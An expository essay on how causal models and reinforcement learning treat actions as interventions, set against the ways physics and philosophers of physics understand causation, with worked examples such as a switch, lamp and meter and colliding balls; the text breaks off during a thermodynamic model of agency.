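# Causal reasoning in reinforcement learning and its relation to causality in physics

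## Reinforcement learning and causal models: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. Causal modelling is a body of mathematics for predicting what happens to a system when somebody changes one part of it. It has roots in statistics, economics, computer science and philosophy. Both fields deal with the consequences of actions, but Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee observe in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that they developed with virtually no contact.

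The basic laws of physics relate the state of a system at one time to its state at another. Unlike reinforcement learning and causal models, they usually contain no term for an action or a cause, and Bertrand Russell denied that advanced physics involves causes at all. An agent that has learned to open a door by pressing a lever has learned what one of its actions brings about. We need exact definitions of the terms used to describe the agent before we can decide whether this is the same as what physics calls a cause.

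### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting for such an agent is the Markov decision process. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six items: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition model P(s' | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s; a reward function R(s, a); a probability distribution over starting states; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history does not help predict what comes next.

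Bareinboim and colleagues use a shop's stockroom as an example. Each day the manager sees how much stock there is (the state), decides whether to order more (the action) and records a profit (the reward). Tomorrow's stock depends on today's stock, the order and the number of customers. Since the manager cannot predict how many customers will come, the transition model gives probabilities for tomorrow's stock.

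A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: given the state, it fixes an action or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so forth. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward today. If Q(s, a) stands for the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, then

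Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) × (the highest Q available in s'),

with the sum running over all next states s'. This is one of the Bellman equations. It breaks a long-range problem into single steps: the value of an action is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

An agent that knows P and R can plan, which means using this equation to compute good actions without trying any. In reinforcement learning the agent usually knows neither. A model-based agent uses an explicit model of its environment to plan or to generate extra practice data. Its designers may supply this model (the Go program AlphaGo was given the rules of the game), or the agent may estimate it from experience. A model-free agent adjusts its values or its policy directly from the rewards it receives. It has no separate component that predicts the environment, but training may still have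 produced a world model in its parameters.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The underlying process is still a Markov decision process, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the hidden state. This setting is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The standard remedy, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues describe in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to have the agent maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

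### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A transition model takes the state as a single block. A causal graph splits a system into variables and has an arrow from X to Y wherever X is a direct cause of Y. Take a switch, a lamp and a meter that registers whether the lamp is lit. The switch is on half the time. When it is on, the lamp lights with probability 0.9; when it is off, the lamp never lights. The meter reads the lamp correctly 95% of the time. The graph is

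Switch → Lamp → Meter.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. Adding the current in the wire as a fourth variable makes the switch a direct cause of the current and only an indirect cause of the lamp's lighting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), such graphs presuppose that a cause makes a difference to its effect, but they presuppose no account of the physical process that connects the two. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. A modeller who omits the arrow from Switch to Meter is committed to the view that the switch affects the reading only through the lamp.

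A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. Write 1 for "on", "lit" or "reads lit" and 0 for the opposite:

- Switch = Hand
- Lamp = Switch × Contact
- Meter = Lamp if Sensor = 1, and 1 − Lamp if Sensor = 0

Hand, Contact and Sensor are noise terms. They stand for whatever the model leaves out (who came into the room, a loose connection, a fault in the meter). They equal 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 respectively, and in this example they are independent of one another. They are the only source of chance in the model, so once their values are set, the equations determine everything else.

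Structural equations have a direction, unlike ordinary algebraic equations. We can rearrange force = mass × acceleration to solve for any of its three terms, but a structural equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right, and rearranging it would change its meaning. Bareinboim and colleagues replace the equals sign with an arrow to show that the right-hand side determines the left.

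When the noise terms are independent and the arrows form no loops, the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the lamp,

P(Switch, Lamp, Meter) = P(Switch) × P(Lamp | Switch) × P(Meter | Lamp).

### Seeing and doing

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for this. In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x, where x is a constant, and the model is solved again with every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into X.

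The same idea gives a formula that needs only the graph and the probabilities. Take the product above and drop the factor for the variable that the intervention sets:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ) over every variable except X.

This formula is called the truncated factorisation. It applies to outcomes in which X has the value x. Any outcome that conflicts with the intervention gets probability zero, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states in its version of the theorem. The formula has several names because different people found it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace it to Robins's 1986 work, where it was called the g-formula, and note that others later rediscovered it independently.

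Now suppose someone in another room sees that the meter reads "lit". How likely is it that the lamp is lit? The lamp is lit with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so a lit lamp with a correct reading has probability 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275. A dark lamp with a false reading of "lit" has probability 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. Hence

P(lamp lit | meter reads lit) = 0.4275 / (0.4275 + 0.0275) ≈ 0.94.

Suppose instead that someone reaches into the meter and forces it to read "lit". The truncated factorisation drops the factor P(Meter | Lamp) and leaves P(Switch) × P(Lamp | Switch), so

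P(lamp lit | do(meter reads lit)) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

That is the same probability as before anybody touched the meter. The reading is excellent evidence about the lamp but doesn't affect it. By contrast, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 whether someone finds the switch on or turns it on, because nothing in the model affects both the switch and the lamp.

Seeing and doing can also give different probabilities when neither variable affects the other but a common cause, called a confounder, affects both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines, though the bananas do not cause the migraines. In this example, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana without intervention and 0.26 if an intervention makes her eat one. The first probability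 is higher because eating a banana is then evidence that she has the deficiency.

Passive data may not be enough to determine the graph. Anything the person in the other room could record about the switch, the lamp and the meter fits the reversed graph, Meter → Lamp → Switch, equally well, because both graphs put the same constraint on the observed frequencies, namely that the switch and the meter are independent once the state of the lamp is known. But the reversed graph would give 0.94 as the result of forcing the meter, while the original gives 0.45. Choosing between them therefore requires something beyond those frequencies, either prior knowledge of how meters work or the experience of having forced one.

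The formula also assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Causal modellers call this modularity or autonomy, and Wang and colleagues point out that real systems can violate it. A treated patient may change her habits or report her symptoms differently, in ways that the equation for the outcome did not include. Similarly, if a person shorts the lamp's circuit while prying open the meter, they have changed more than do(meter reads lit) specifies, and 0.45 no longer applies.

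### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The lamp supplies a question for each.

| Level | Question | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The meter reads "lit". How likely is the lamp to be lit? | P(lamp lit \| meter reads lit) | 0.94 |
| Intervention | If someone forces the meter to read "lit", how likely is the lamp to be lit? | P(lamp lit \| do(meter reads lit)) | 0.45 |
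| Counterfactual | The lamp is dark. Would it have been lit if the switch had been on? | P(lamp lit with switch on \| lamp is in fact dark) | 0.82 |

The last answer takes three steps. The first is to update the noise terms using what happened. The lamp is dark with probability 0.55, and the probability that the lamp is dark, the switch is off and the contact is sound is 0.45. Given a dark lamp, the contact is therefore sound with probability 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The second step is to replace the equation for the switch with Switch = 1. The third is to solve the model with the updated noise. The lamp now lights whenever the contact is sound, so the answer is about 0.82. This is lower than the 0.9 that turning on the switch gives in general, because a dark lamp is some evidence that the contact is faulty.

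Interventions (the second level) and counterfactuals (the third) are easy to confuse because both involve a "what if". Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly; you call heads and lose. An intervention concerns what a choice does across all tosses, so calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, because either wins half the time. The counterfactual holds fixed how this coin fell, so calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

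Each level requires more knowledge than the one below. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) proves that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. The reversed lamp graph is an example at the first level. In an example at the second level, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asbestos causes lung cancer, 11% of people exposed to it develop the disease compared with 6% of those not exposed, and exposure and cancer have no common cause. Ted was exposed and has the disease. The probability that he would have stayed healthy without the asbestos could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1, because the two percentages do not determine how many of the exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway. A full structural causal model, including the distribution of its noise terms, would determine the probability.

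A reinforcement-learning agent that tries out its own actions works at the second level. Bareinboim and colleagues treat a policy as an intervention because the agent's decision rule replaces the mechanism that would otherwise have produced the action. The intervention do(X = x) fixes the action at one value, but a policy can let it vary with the state, so Deng and colleagues class a policy as a "soft" intervention. When the stockroom agent places its own orders and watches the shelves, it collects samples from P(s' | s, do(a)).

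An agent that studies the old manager's records is at the first level. Its estimates of P(s' | s, a) may differ from the effects of ordering if some unrecorded factor, such as news of a coming holiday, affected both the manager's orders and the sales. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the one transition model and one reward function of a Markov decision process describe a single level of the hierarchy, observational or interventional, and that the standard notation P(s' | s, a) is the same for both.

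An agent must choose among possible actions, so it needs the probabilities that would hold after it took each one. An agent that was trying to light the lamp and relied on the figure of 0.94 would force the meter. The lamp would then be off 55% of the time, whereas turning on the switch would light it 90% of the time.

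## What physics means by cause

Physicists use the word "cause" in at least four ways. They may mean the limit that the speed of light places on influence, the way the laws of motion link one state of a system to another, the transfer of energy or momentum between objects, or the one-way character of processes such as the melting of ice. None of these is the operation do(X = x). Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, doubts that there is any fact about which notion captures the essence of causation. But the notions differ in what an agent can do with them. An agent that wants to light the lamp needs to know why it should turn the switch and leave the meter alone.

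### Light cones

In relativity, an event is a point in space at a moment in time. Take two events a distance Δx apart in space and Δt apart in time, and let c be the speed of light. A signal can travel from the earlier to the later only if

Δx ≤ cΔt.

The events that meet this condition for a given event make up its light cone. The past half contains everything that could have affected the event, and the future half contains everything it could affect. Physicists call two events "spacelike separated" if each lies outside the other's cone. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth, so nothing that happens on the Sun at noon can affect anything on Earth at 12:05.

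Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two spacelike separated events came first. If one such event could influence the other, some observers would find the effect happening before its cause.

Quantum field theory, which describes particles and all the forces except gravity, has a matching condition called microcausality. The theory represents each measurable quantity by an operator, a mathematical object that acts on the quantum state. The order of two operators can matter, so that AB differs from BA. Microcausality requires that it not matter at spacelike separation:

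A(x)B(y) − B(y)A(x) = 0 whenever x and y are spacelike separated.

Suppose an experimenter at x performs an operation on the field there, represented by an operator U with U†U = 1. Before the operation, measurements of B at y have the average ⟨B⟩. Afterwards the average is ⟨U†BU⟩. Since U commutes with B, this equals ⟨U†UB⟩ = ⟨B⟩, so nothing the experimenter does at x changes the average at y.

This rules out influence between the two places but allows correlation, and quantum theory predicts correlations that are hard to explain causally. In the standard experiment, two distant laboratories each measure one particle of an entangled pair. Each laboratory chooses between two settings, 1 and 2, and records +1 or −1. Let E(a, b) be the average product of the results when the first laboratory uses setting a and the second uses setting b. John Bell's theorem, in its most common form, states that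 E(1,1) + E(1,2) + E(2,1) − E(2,2) cannot exceed 2 if each result depends only on the local setting and on common causes in the past, and the settings are independent of those causes. Quantum theory allows 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2. Spekkens (2025), in *Causal Inference Meets Quantum Physics*, describes the theorem as an early piece of causal inference. He and Christopher Wood had earlier shown that a classical causal model can still reproduce the correlations if it has an extra arrow, for example from one laboratory's setting to the other's result, but only by fine tuning. Each laboratory's results, taken alone, are statistically independent of the distant setting, so the model's probabilities must take exactly the values that cancel the extra influence in those results. One can accept that coincidence or revise the rules of causal modelling for quantum systems.

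Light cones give a necessary condition for influence, but not a sufficient one. The switch, the lamp and the meter are close enough together to affect one another within a tiny fraction of a second, so the geometry is compatible with both the true causal graph and the reversed one. The two halves of a light cone also have the same shape, so physicists need other grounds for labeling one of them "future".

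### Determination by the laws

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system at an instant consists of the positions and velocities of all its particles. Given the forces, the laws of motion normally fix the state at every other time. Laplace took this to be causation, regarding the present state of the universe as the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next.

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, argued that the relation has too little in common with causation to be called causation.

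1. Philosophers' "law of causality" holds that for every event there is a second event that always follows it after some fixed interval. There has to be an interval, because time is continuous and no two instants are next to each other.
2. The law is trivial unless events recur. An event must therefore be something loosely described, such as putting a penny into a ticket machine, with no mention of the penny's exact temperature.
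3. Something may go wrong during the interval. An earthquake may wreck the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny does not guarantee the ticket.
4. To get a guarantee, one must include the surroundings in the cause. But the more one includes, the less likely the cause is to happen twice, and the state of the whole universe almost certainly never recurs.
5. Advanced sciences do without such laws. They use differential equations, which relate the state of a system at an instant to its rates of change at that instant. Of bodies moving under gravity, Russell wrote that "there is merely a formula".
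6. The formula makes earlier states a function of later ones in exactly the sense in which it makes later states a function of earlier ones.

Russell concluded that philosophers should give up the word "cause", but he did not keep to this view. By 1927 he was writing that all science rests on induction and causality (Frisch 2020, *Notes to Causation in Physics*).

We can check the last step on a simple case. A 1 kg ball moving at 2 m/s hits another 1 kg ball at rest head-on, and no kinetic energy is lost. If the velocities afterwards are v₁ and v₂, conservation of momentum gives v₁ + v₂ = 2 and conservation of energy gives v₁² + v₂² = 4. Only two pairs satisfy both equations, (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first pair would mean the balls had passed through each other, so the first ball stops and the second leaves at 2 m/s.

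Now suppose we know only the velocities after the collision, 0 for the first ball and 2 m/s for the second. The same two equations apply to the velocities before it and have the same two solutions, one of which we can exclude by the same reasoning. The first ball must have arrived at 2 m/s and the second must have been at rest. This calculation is as certain as the forward one. If we played a film of the collision backwards, we would see the second ball come in and knock the first one away, and that motion also obeys Newton's laws.

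Russell argued that people think causes determine effects, and not the reverse, because they describe effects less precisely than causes. Many different things can cause a man's death, but only because "death" is such a rough description of an outcome. If the cause is a dose of arsenic and the effect is the exact state of the world five minutes later, then one cause has many possible effects.

The first four steps are only weak objections to the causal models used today, because they apply to sequences that never have exceptions. A structural causal model doesn't require such sequences, since its noise terms allow for events like the earthquake. The last two steps still hold, because nothing in the equations for the two balls corresponds to a causal arrow.

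The laws of physics do not always determine what happens next. In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton (2003) imagines a particle at the top of a frictionless dome, shaped so that Newton's second law becomes d²r/dt² = √r, where r is the distance from the top along the surface. In one solution, the particle stays at r = 0 forever. In another, it sits at the top until some time T and then slides off according to r = (t − T)⁴/144. This solution works for every value of T, and the theory gives no probabilities for the different values. The example needs a peculiar dome, on which the force rises infinitely steeply at the top, but Norton claims only that Newton's laws permit it. Quantum theory is indeterministic in a more familiar way. Even the fullest description of a radium-221 atom gives only a probability of one half that it will decay within its half-life of about 30 seconds.

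Some philosophers reject Russell's starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* attributes to Tim Maudlin the view that the dynamical laws are themselves causal, because earlier states produce later ones in virtue of them. A defender of this view can accept the arithmetic of the collision, but has to argue on other grounds that production runs from earlier to later, because the equations don't include that direction.

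### Processes that carry conserved quantities

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe explained causation in terms of conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In their theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that carries a conserved quantity. A causal interaction occurs when two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity.

The definition separates real processes from apparent ones. If a searchlight sweeps across a distant cloud, the bright spot can cross the cloud faster than light. The spot's motion is not a causal process, because each part of the cloud receives its light directly from the lamp and the spot carries no energy across the cloud. When the balls touch, the first loses 2 kg·m/s of momentum and the second gains it, so their collision is clearly causal.

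This still does not show which ball acted on which. To an observer travelling alongside the first ball at 2 m/s, that ball starts at rest, and the second comes towards it at 2 m/s, hits it and stops. The first observer finds that 2 joules of energy went from the first ball to the second, and the travelling observer finds that 2 joules went the other way. They agree that the balls interacted, but both descriptions of the direction are equally consistent with the conservation laws.

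The account also has trouble with causes that work by interruption. Turning off a switch makes a lamp go dark by cutting off its energy supply, even though no energy travels from the switch to the lamp.

Norton grants that the conserved-quantity account identifies the processes physicists would call causal better than any other account he knows. He objects to using it as a universal principle, because someone has to choose which conserved quantities count. If the list is short, the principle may turn out to be false. In general relativity, for instance, one often cannot define the energy of an extended system. If any quantity is allowed, one can be invented to make any process count as causal.

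Ismael considers this account compatible with the interventionist one. She regards causal processes as the structure that supports the relations experimenters find by intervening. That seems right for the lamp. A person who wants light only needs to know that the switch works, and an electrician can explain why it works by tracing the current through the wires.

### Cartwright's reply to Russell

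Nothing so far distinguishes turning the switch from forcing the meter. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) used this kind of distinction to argue against Russell. She had received a letter from TIAA, an insurer of college teachers, whose policyholders live longer on average than the customers of ordinary insurers. TIAA acknowledged in the letter that buying a policy would not make her live longer. Similarly, canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, but burying contaminated blankets did not. Cartwright takes these facts to be true whatever anyone believes or wants.

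Nancy Cartwright divides laws of nature into causal laws and laws of association, which describe how often two qualities or quantities occur together. The equations of physics are laws of association. She agrees with Russell that one cannot derive causal laws from laws of association, since two worlds could share all their laws of association and differ in their causal laws. But she argues that Russell was wrong to think science could drop causal laws, because the difference between an effective strategy and an ineffective one depends on them.

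Her argument depends on which factors we hold fixed. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers happen to exercise much more than other people. Let the probabilities of disease be as follows.

| | Exercises | Does not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Non-smoker | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Smoking raises the rate of heart disease both among people who exercise (from 0.05 to 0.10) and among people who don't (from 0.30 to 0.40). But if 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13 among smokers and 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.275 among non-smokers. Someone who relied on these overall rates would wrongly conclude that taking up smoking lowers their risk of heart disease.

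Cartwright's rule is that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that is alike in all the other causes of E. To judge a strategy S for reaching a goal G, one averages over those situations K, using their frequencies in the whole population:

Σ P(G | S, K) P(K).

If half the population smokes, then half of it exercises, and the averages are 0.25 with smoking and 0.175 without. The truncated factorisation gives the same numbers when exercise is the only common cause.

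The rule requires K to contain the other causes of the goal and nothing else. Cartwright's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected at a higher rate than men overall but at about the same rate in most departments. The overall rate was higher because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Dividing the applicants by department answered the charge of discrimination. If dividing them by skill at roller skating had also made the difference disappear, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. Choosing the right division requires already knowing that the choice of department affects admission and that roller skating does not.

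Cartwright's argument establishes that anyone who acts needs information that laws of association leave out. As a substitute for causation, Russell was willing to call any sufficiently frequent sequence causal. Night would then count as the cause of day, but nobody can bring on the morning by making it dark. Cartwright's argument does not put causes into the equations for the two balls, and her rule does not define causation, since the word "cause" appears on both sides of it.

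### Entropy and the direction of causation

Every known effective strategy involves acting at one time to influence what happens later. The basic laws of physics don't supply this direction, so most attempts to explain it start from thermodynamics. The entropy of a system measures how many microscopic arrangements of its particles fit its large-scale description. If there are W such arrangements, the entropy is k log W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A glass of lukewarm water has far more possible arrangements than the same matter in the form of warm water and an ice cube.

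Ismael sets out the philosopher David Albert's version, which has three parts: Newton's laws, a probability distribution over the microscopic arrangements that fit a given large-scale state, and the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began with very low entropy. The Past Hypothesis is needed because the other two parts work equally well in both directions of time. Given a half-melted ice cube, they imply that it will almost certainly be more melted in ten minutes, but also that it was almost certainly more melted ten minutes ago and has been growing since, which is false. The Past Hypothesis excludes such histories.

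Albert and Barry Loewer use the same three parts to explain why we can affect the future and not the past. They hold fixed the present large-scale state of the world, including every book and photograph, except for one small difference, such as whether a hand presses a switch. They then compute the probability of other events given each alternative, the laws and the Past Hypothesis. The small difference can change the large-scale future a great deal, but it leaves the large-scale past almost unchanged because the records and the low-entropy beginning already constrain the past.

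If the laws are deterministic, then for the hand to have done something else, the microscopic arrangement of particles would have had to be slightly different at every earlier time. Russell likewise wrote that if our present wishes were different, the past would be different. On Albert's account this is true but useless, because the differences are too fine to observe or bring about deliberately.

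Entropy stays constant in the ideal collision, so the film looks natural in both directions. Real balls click and warm up slightly when they collide, so the reversed film would show sound waves and heat converging on the balls at just the right moment to speed them up. The Past Hypothesis makes such a history improbable.

Philosophers disagree somewhat about the form of the time-asymmetric assumption. Ismael reports that Mathias Frisch thinks it would work equally well to assume that the microscopic state is random at the beginning and not at the end, while David Wallace also thinks that the early universe's uniformity matters more than its entropy. She adds that it is unclear whether the account of the whole universe implies the corresponding account of a glass of water. Every version relies on some condition in the early universe to supply the time asymmetry that the laws lack.

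### Intervening in a system that contains everything

Interventionists, of whom James Woodward is the best known, hold that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In the lamp example, someone can intervene from outside the model by flipping the switch, because the hand on the switch is not one of the three variables. But a model of the whole universe includes everything, so nothing outside it could intervene.

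Suppose the two balls are all there is, and we want to know what would follow if the second ball left the collision at 3 m/s instead of 2, with the first still at rest. If we run the laws backwards, we find that the first ball must have arrived at 3 m/s, so our change has altered the past. If we insist that it arrived at 2 m/s, the collision has created 1 kg·m/s of momentum, which breaks the laws. In a laboratory, somebody can push the ball, and the extra momentum comes from their hand. But the hand is also made of particles, and once we include it in the system, the same laws determine the push as well as the collision.

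As Ismael puts it, laws for the whole universe settle which complete histories are possible, but to make a claim about an intervention, we suppose something that those laws forbid. She answers that experimenters can intervene without breaking the laws if they use a variable whose own causes are uncorrelated with the quantities under study, such as a coin flip, a random number generator or a laboratory assistant's whim. The world also has to consist of parts that follow their own laws and that people can isolate and study one at a time. Russell had allowed for such parts, which he called "practically isolated" systems, but he thought they had no theoretical importance in a finished science.

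In *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), Norton takes intervention to be a human notion that the theory cannot define further. He accepts that causal talk of this kind does not apply to the early universe, where nobody could have intervened. Huw Price goes further and holds that the direction of causation is relative to the situation of agents.

### Folk science or part of physics

Norton argues more broadly that physics does not need a principle of causality and has never had one that lasted. Aristotle explained motion partly by its goals, but seventeenth-century mechanics stopped using goals as explanations. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet by the nineteenth century physicists had accepted that gravity did so. They then identified causation with determinism, which quantum theory overturned. Many philosophers now hold that causes change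 the probabilities of their effects, but this account does not fit the particle on the dome, because Newtonian mechanics assigns no probabilities to when it will move.

Norton poses a dilemma. Either the claim that nature is causal restricts what a science may contain, in which case somebody must state a restriction that survives new discoveries, or it restricts nothing and is empty. He does not dismiss causes as fictions, but considers them as real as caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists took heat to be. Caloric does not exist, but heat flowing along a metal bar behaves as if it did, provided that none of the heat turns into work. By 2022 Norton had also softened the second half of the dilemma, saying that a causal label need not be empty. He considers the interventionist label useful because it picks out processes that people can manipulate.

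Frisch defends causal reasoning as a legitimate part of physics. *Causal Reasoning in Physics* (Blanchard 2015), a review of Frisch's book of the same title, notes that most philosophers of physics side with Russell, whereas Frisch considers causal notions indispensable to our best theories. In *No Place for Causes?*, Frisch argues that the symmetry of the laws does not rule these notions out. His positive argument is about how physicists reason from incomplete data. An astronomer who sees the same point of light through several telescopes infers that there is a star. She cannot infer this from the equations for light alone, because she would need the state of the electromagnetic field over an enormous region and knows it only at the telescopes. The equations also allow waves to have converged on the telescopes from empty space by coincidence. She rules that out by assuming that waves from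 unrelated places are uncorrelated, so that a correlation indicates a common source. Causal modellers make the same assumption when they treat noise terms as independent.

Blanchard's article in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also gives the obvious response. If such inferences are useful only because physicists do not know the exact initial conditions, then causation reflects their ignorance, and a complete description of the world could omit it. This response carries some weight against the claim that causes are fundamental, but it doesn't help the astronomer, who will never have the complete data, or anyone else who observes a small part of the world and has to act on it.

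| Notion | What it relates | Directed? | Needs an outside? | Identifies effective actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cones and microcausality | Events that a signal could or could not connect | No; physicists label one half of the cone "future" on other grounds | Light cones do not; the no-influence result supposes an experimenter who can choose an operation | Only rules some out |
| Determination by laws | The whole state at one time and the whole state at another | No | No | No |
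| Conserved quantities | Objects that meet and exchange energy, momentum or charge | No | No | No; it misses switching a lamp off |
| Entropy and a low-entropy past | The large-scale past and future | Yes, from past to future | No, though its use for decisions compares alternative actions | In principle, through probabilities too complex to compute; in practice it only rules out acting on the past |
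| Interventionism | Variables in a chosen model | Yes, from the variable set to those that respond | Yes | Yes |

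## How an agent that intervenes can exist in a physical world

An intervention needs something outside the system to carry it out, and the universe as a whole has no outside. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a Markov decision process represents the action and the state of the environment separately, and its equations do not allow for an agent that is part of the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents that are separate from their environment "dualistic". One of its examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that does reasonably well in every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so it could never exist inside one of those environments.

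A robot that manages a stockroom is made of the same kinds of atoms as the shelves, and the same physical laws govern both. Physicists and philosophers have proposed several explanations of how such a robot can still intervene without breaking those laws. These explanations attribute its apparent freedom to a boundary between it and the rest of the world, but they differ on how much of causation depends on that boundary.

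### Agency as an effective description

An effective theory describes a system at a given scale with a few variables and leaves out details that hardly matter there. It is accurate within a limited range, and physicists can often work out where it fails. For example, a builder can assume that a falling brick accelerates at the same rate at any height. The true rate is about 0.3% lower at 10 km than at the ground, and about 11% lower at 400 km, roughly where the International Space Station orbits.

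In *Causality in Physics and Effective Theories of Agency*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Roberts and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose treating agency in a similar way. They combine reinforcement learning with theoretical physics and ask how intelligent agents can arise as a useful effective description in some environments.

The stockroom shows what such a description leaves out. The robot contains more than 10²⁶ atoms, but to predict tomorrow's stock, one only needs to know today's stock and what the robot ordered. The currents in its processor make no further difference. If m stands for the complete microscopic state of the robot's insides, the description requires that

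P(s' | s, a, m) = P(s' | s, a).

When this holds, one can treat the action a as the intervention do(a) and ignore what produced it. A policy then summarises what happens inside the robot, and a transition model summarises everything else.

The equation fails if the outcome depends on more than the robot's order. For example, if the robot's processor gives off enough heat to spoil the stock, the model needs another variable. The description also depends on the timescale, since the robot places one order over a day, but a microsecond of its operation contains only changing voltages.

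### When another agent predicts the action

The equation fails more seriously when something in the environment responds to how the agent chooses as well as to what it chooses. Roberts and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this kind of failure, in which other agents can predict the agent's actions.

For example, suppose that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors knows the player's policy but not the individual throws, and that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the opponent will always play paper. The player then loses 50% of the games and wins 20%, for an average of −0.3.

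The value of playing rock depends on the player's policy, because the opponent's throw depends on that policy. If the policy is always to play rock, the opponent plays paper and rock is worth −1. If it is always to play scissors, the opponent plays rock, so a single throw of rock would be worth 0. If it is always to play paper, the opponent plays scissors, and a single throw of rock would be worth 1. The Bellman equation needs one value Q(s, a) for each action, but here that value is undefined until the policy is fixed. The player's best policy is to choose each throw with probability 1/3, which gives an average of 0 whatever the opponent does.

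Roberts and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a broader framework that includes theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend. In the game, the model would then include the opponent's beliefs about the player. The causal graph would have two paths from the player to the result, one through the throw and one through the opponent's knowledge of the policy. Changing a single throw would therefore be a different intervention from changing the policy, with different effects.

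They also comment on what this implies for superintelligence and on whether physical bounds could limit such predictors. Relativity sets one bound. Suppose the player bases each throw on light arriving from a distant star, and the opponent must commit one second before the light arrives. The light is then still about 300,000 km away, and no signal could have reached the opponent ahead of it, so the opponent can only guess from the star's past behaviour. Quantum theory sets another, since nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay better than the theory's probabilities allow.

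These bounds apply only to agents that draw on such sources. If a policy is a deterministic program, anyone who has a copy and knows the inputs can compute its actions in advance. The usual split between agent and environment therefore describes a program poorly when other people have copies of it, even if it works well for the same program in a stockroom.

### Disregarding where an action came from

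Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, defines an agent more broadly, as a system whose physical links a given account leaves out. For example, a gas warms up when an agent compresses it, whether the agent is a person pushing a piston or a wind driving air down a mountainside. Someone studying only the gas does not need to explain the person or the wind.

Statements about agents and conditional statements, such as "whenever the volume shrinks, the temperature rises", can therefore replace each other. Rovelli distinguishes kinds of agent by what the account leaves out. A meteorite is an *external* agent if we are describing the surface of the Moon and do not care why the meteorite came. A computer that controls a door is an *internal* agent, because its workings are complicated but we could reconstruct them. A person deciding whether to open the door is an *independent* agent, because their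 workings are too complicated for us to reconstruct. A *random* agent has truly probabilistic dynamics. Rovelli sees no reason to consider agents that violate physical laws.

This explains how an agent can seem free without breaking any laws, but not why agents affect only the future. When two balls collide, the laws let us hold their earlier motion fixed and say that the collision made a difference to their later motion, but they also let us do the reverse. People hold the past fixed because they remember it and can't influence it. But people are physical systems too, so we still need to explain why they can remember the past but not influence it.

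Rovelli argues that the direction has to come from thermodynamics, and he shows how with a simple model:

1. A hot body, the "agent", has temperature T_a. A colder "world" has temperature T_w and consists of N parts that all have the same energy.
2. The two interact rarely and weakly, so the hot body cools slowly. Between interactions, the N parts have time to even out their energies.
3. At each interaction, a small amount of heat Q usually passes from the hot body to one of the parts, and which one depends on microscopic details. For a while, that part has more energy than the others.
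4. All the possible histories therefore look alike on the large scale before the interaction and differ afterwards. Someone who sees which part has warmed up gains log₂ N bits of information.
5. Entropy has increased by Q/T_w − Q/T_a, and this increase has to pay for the information.

In ordinary units, the last condition is

k ln N < Q/T_w − Q/T_a.

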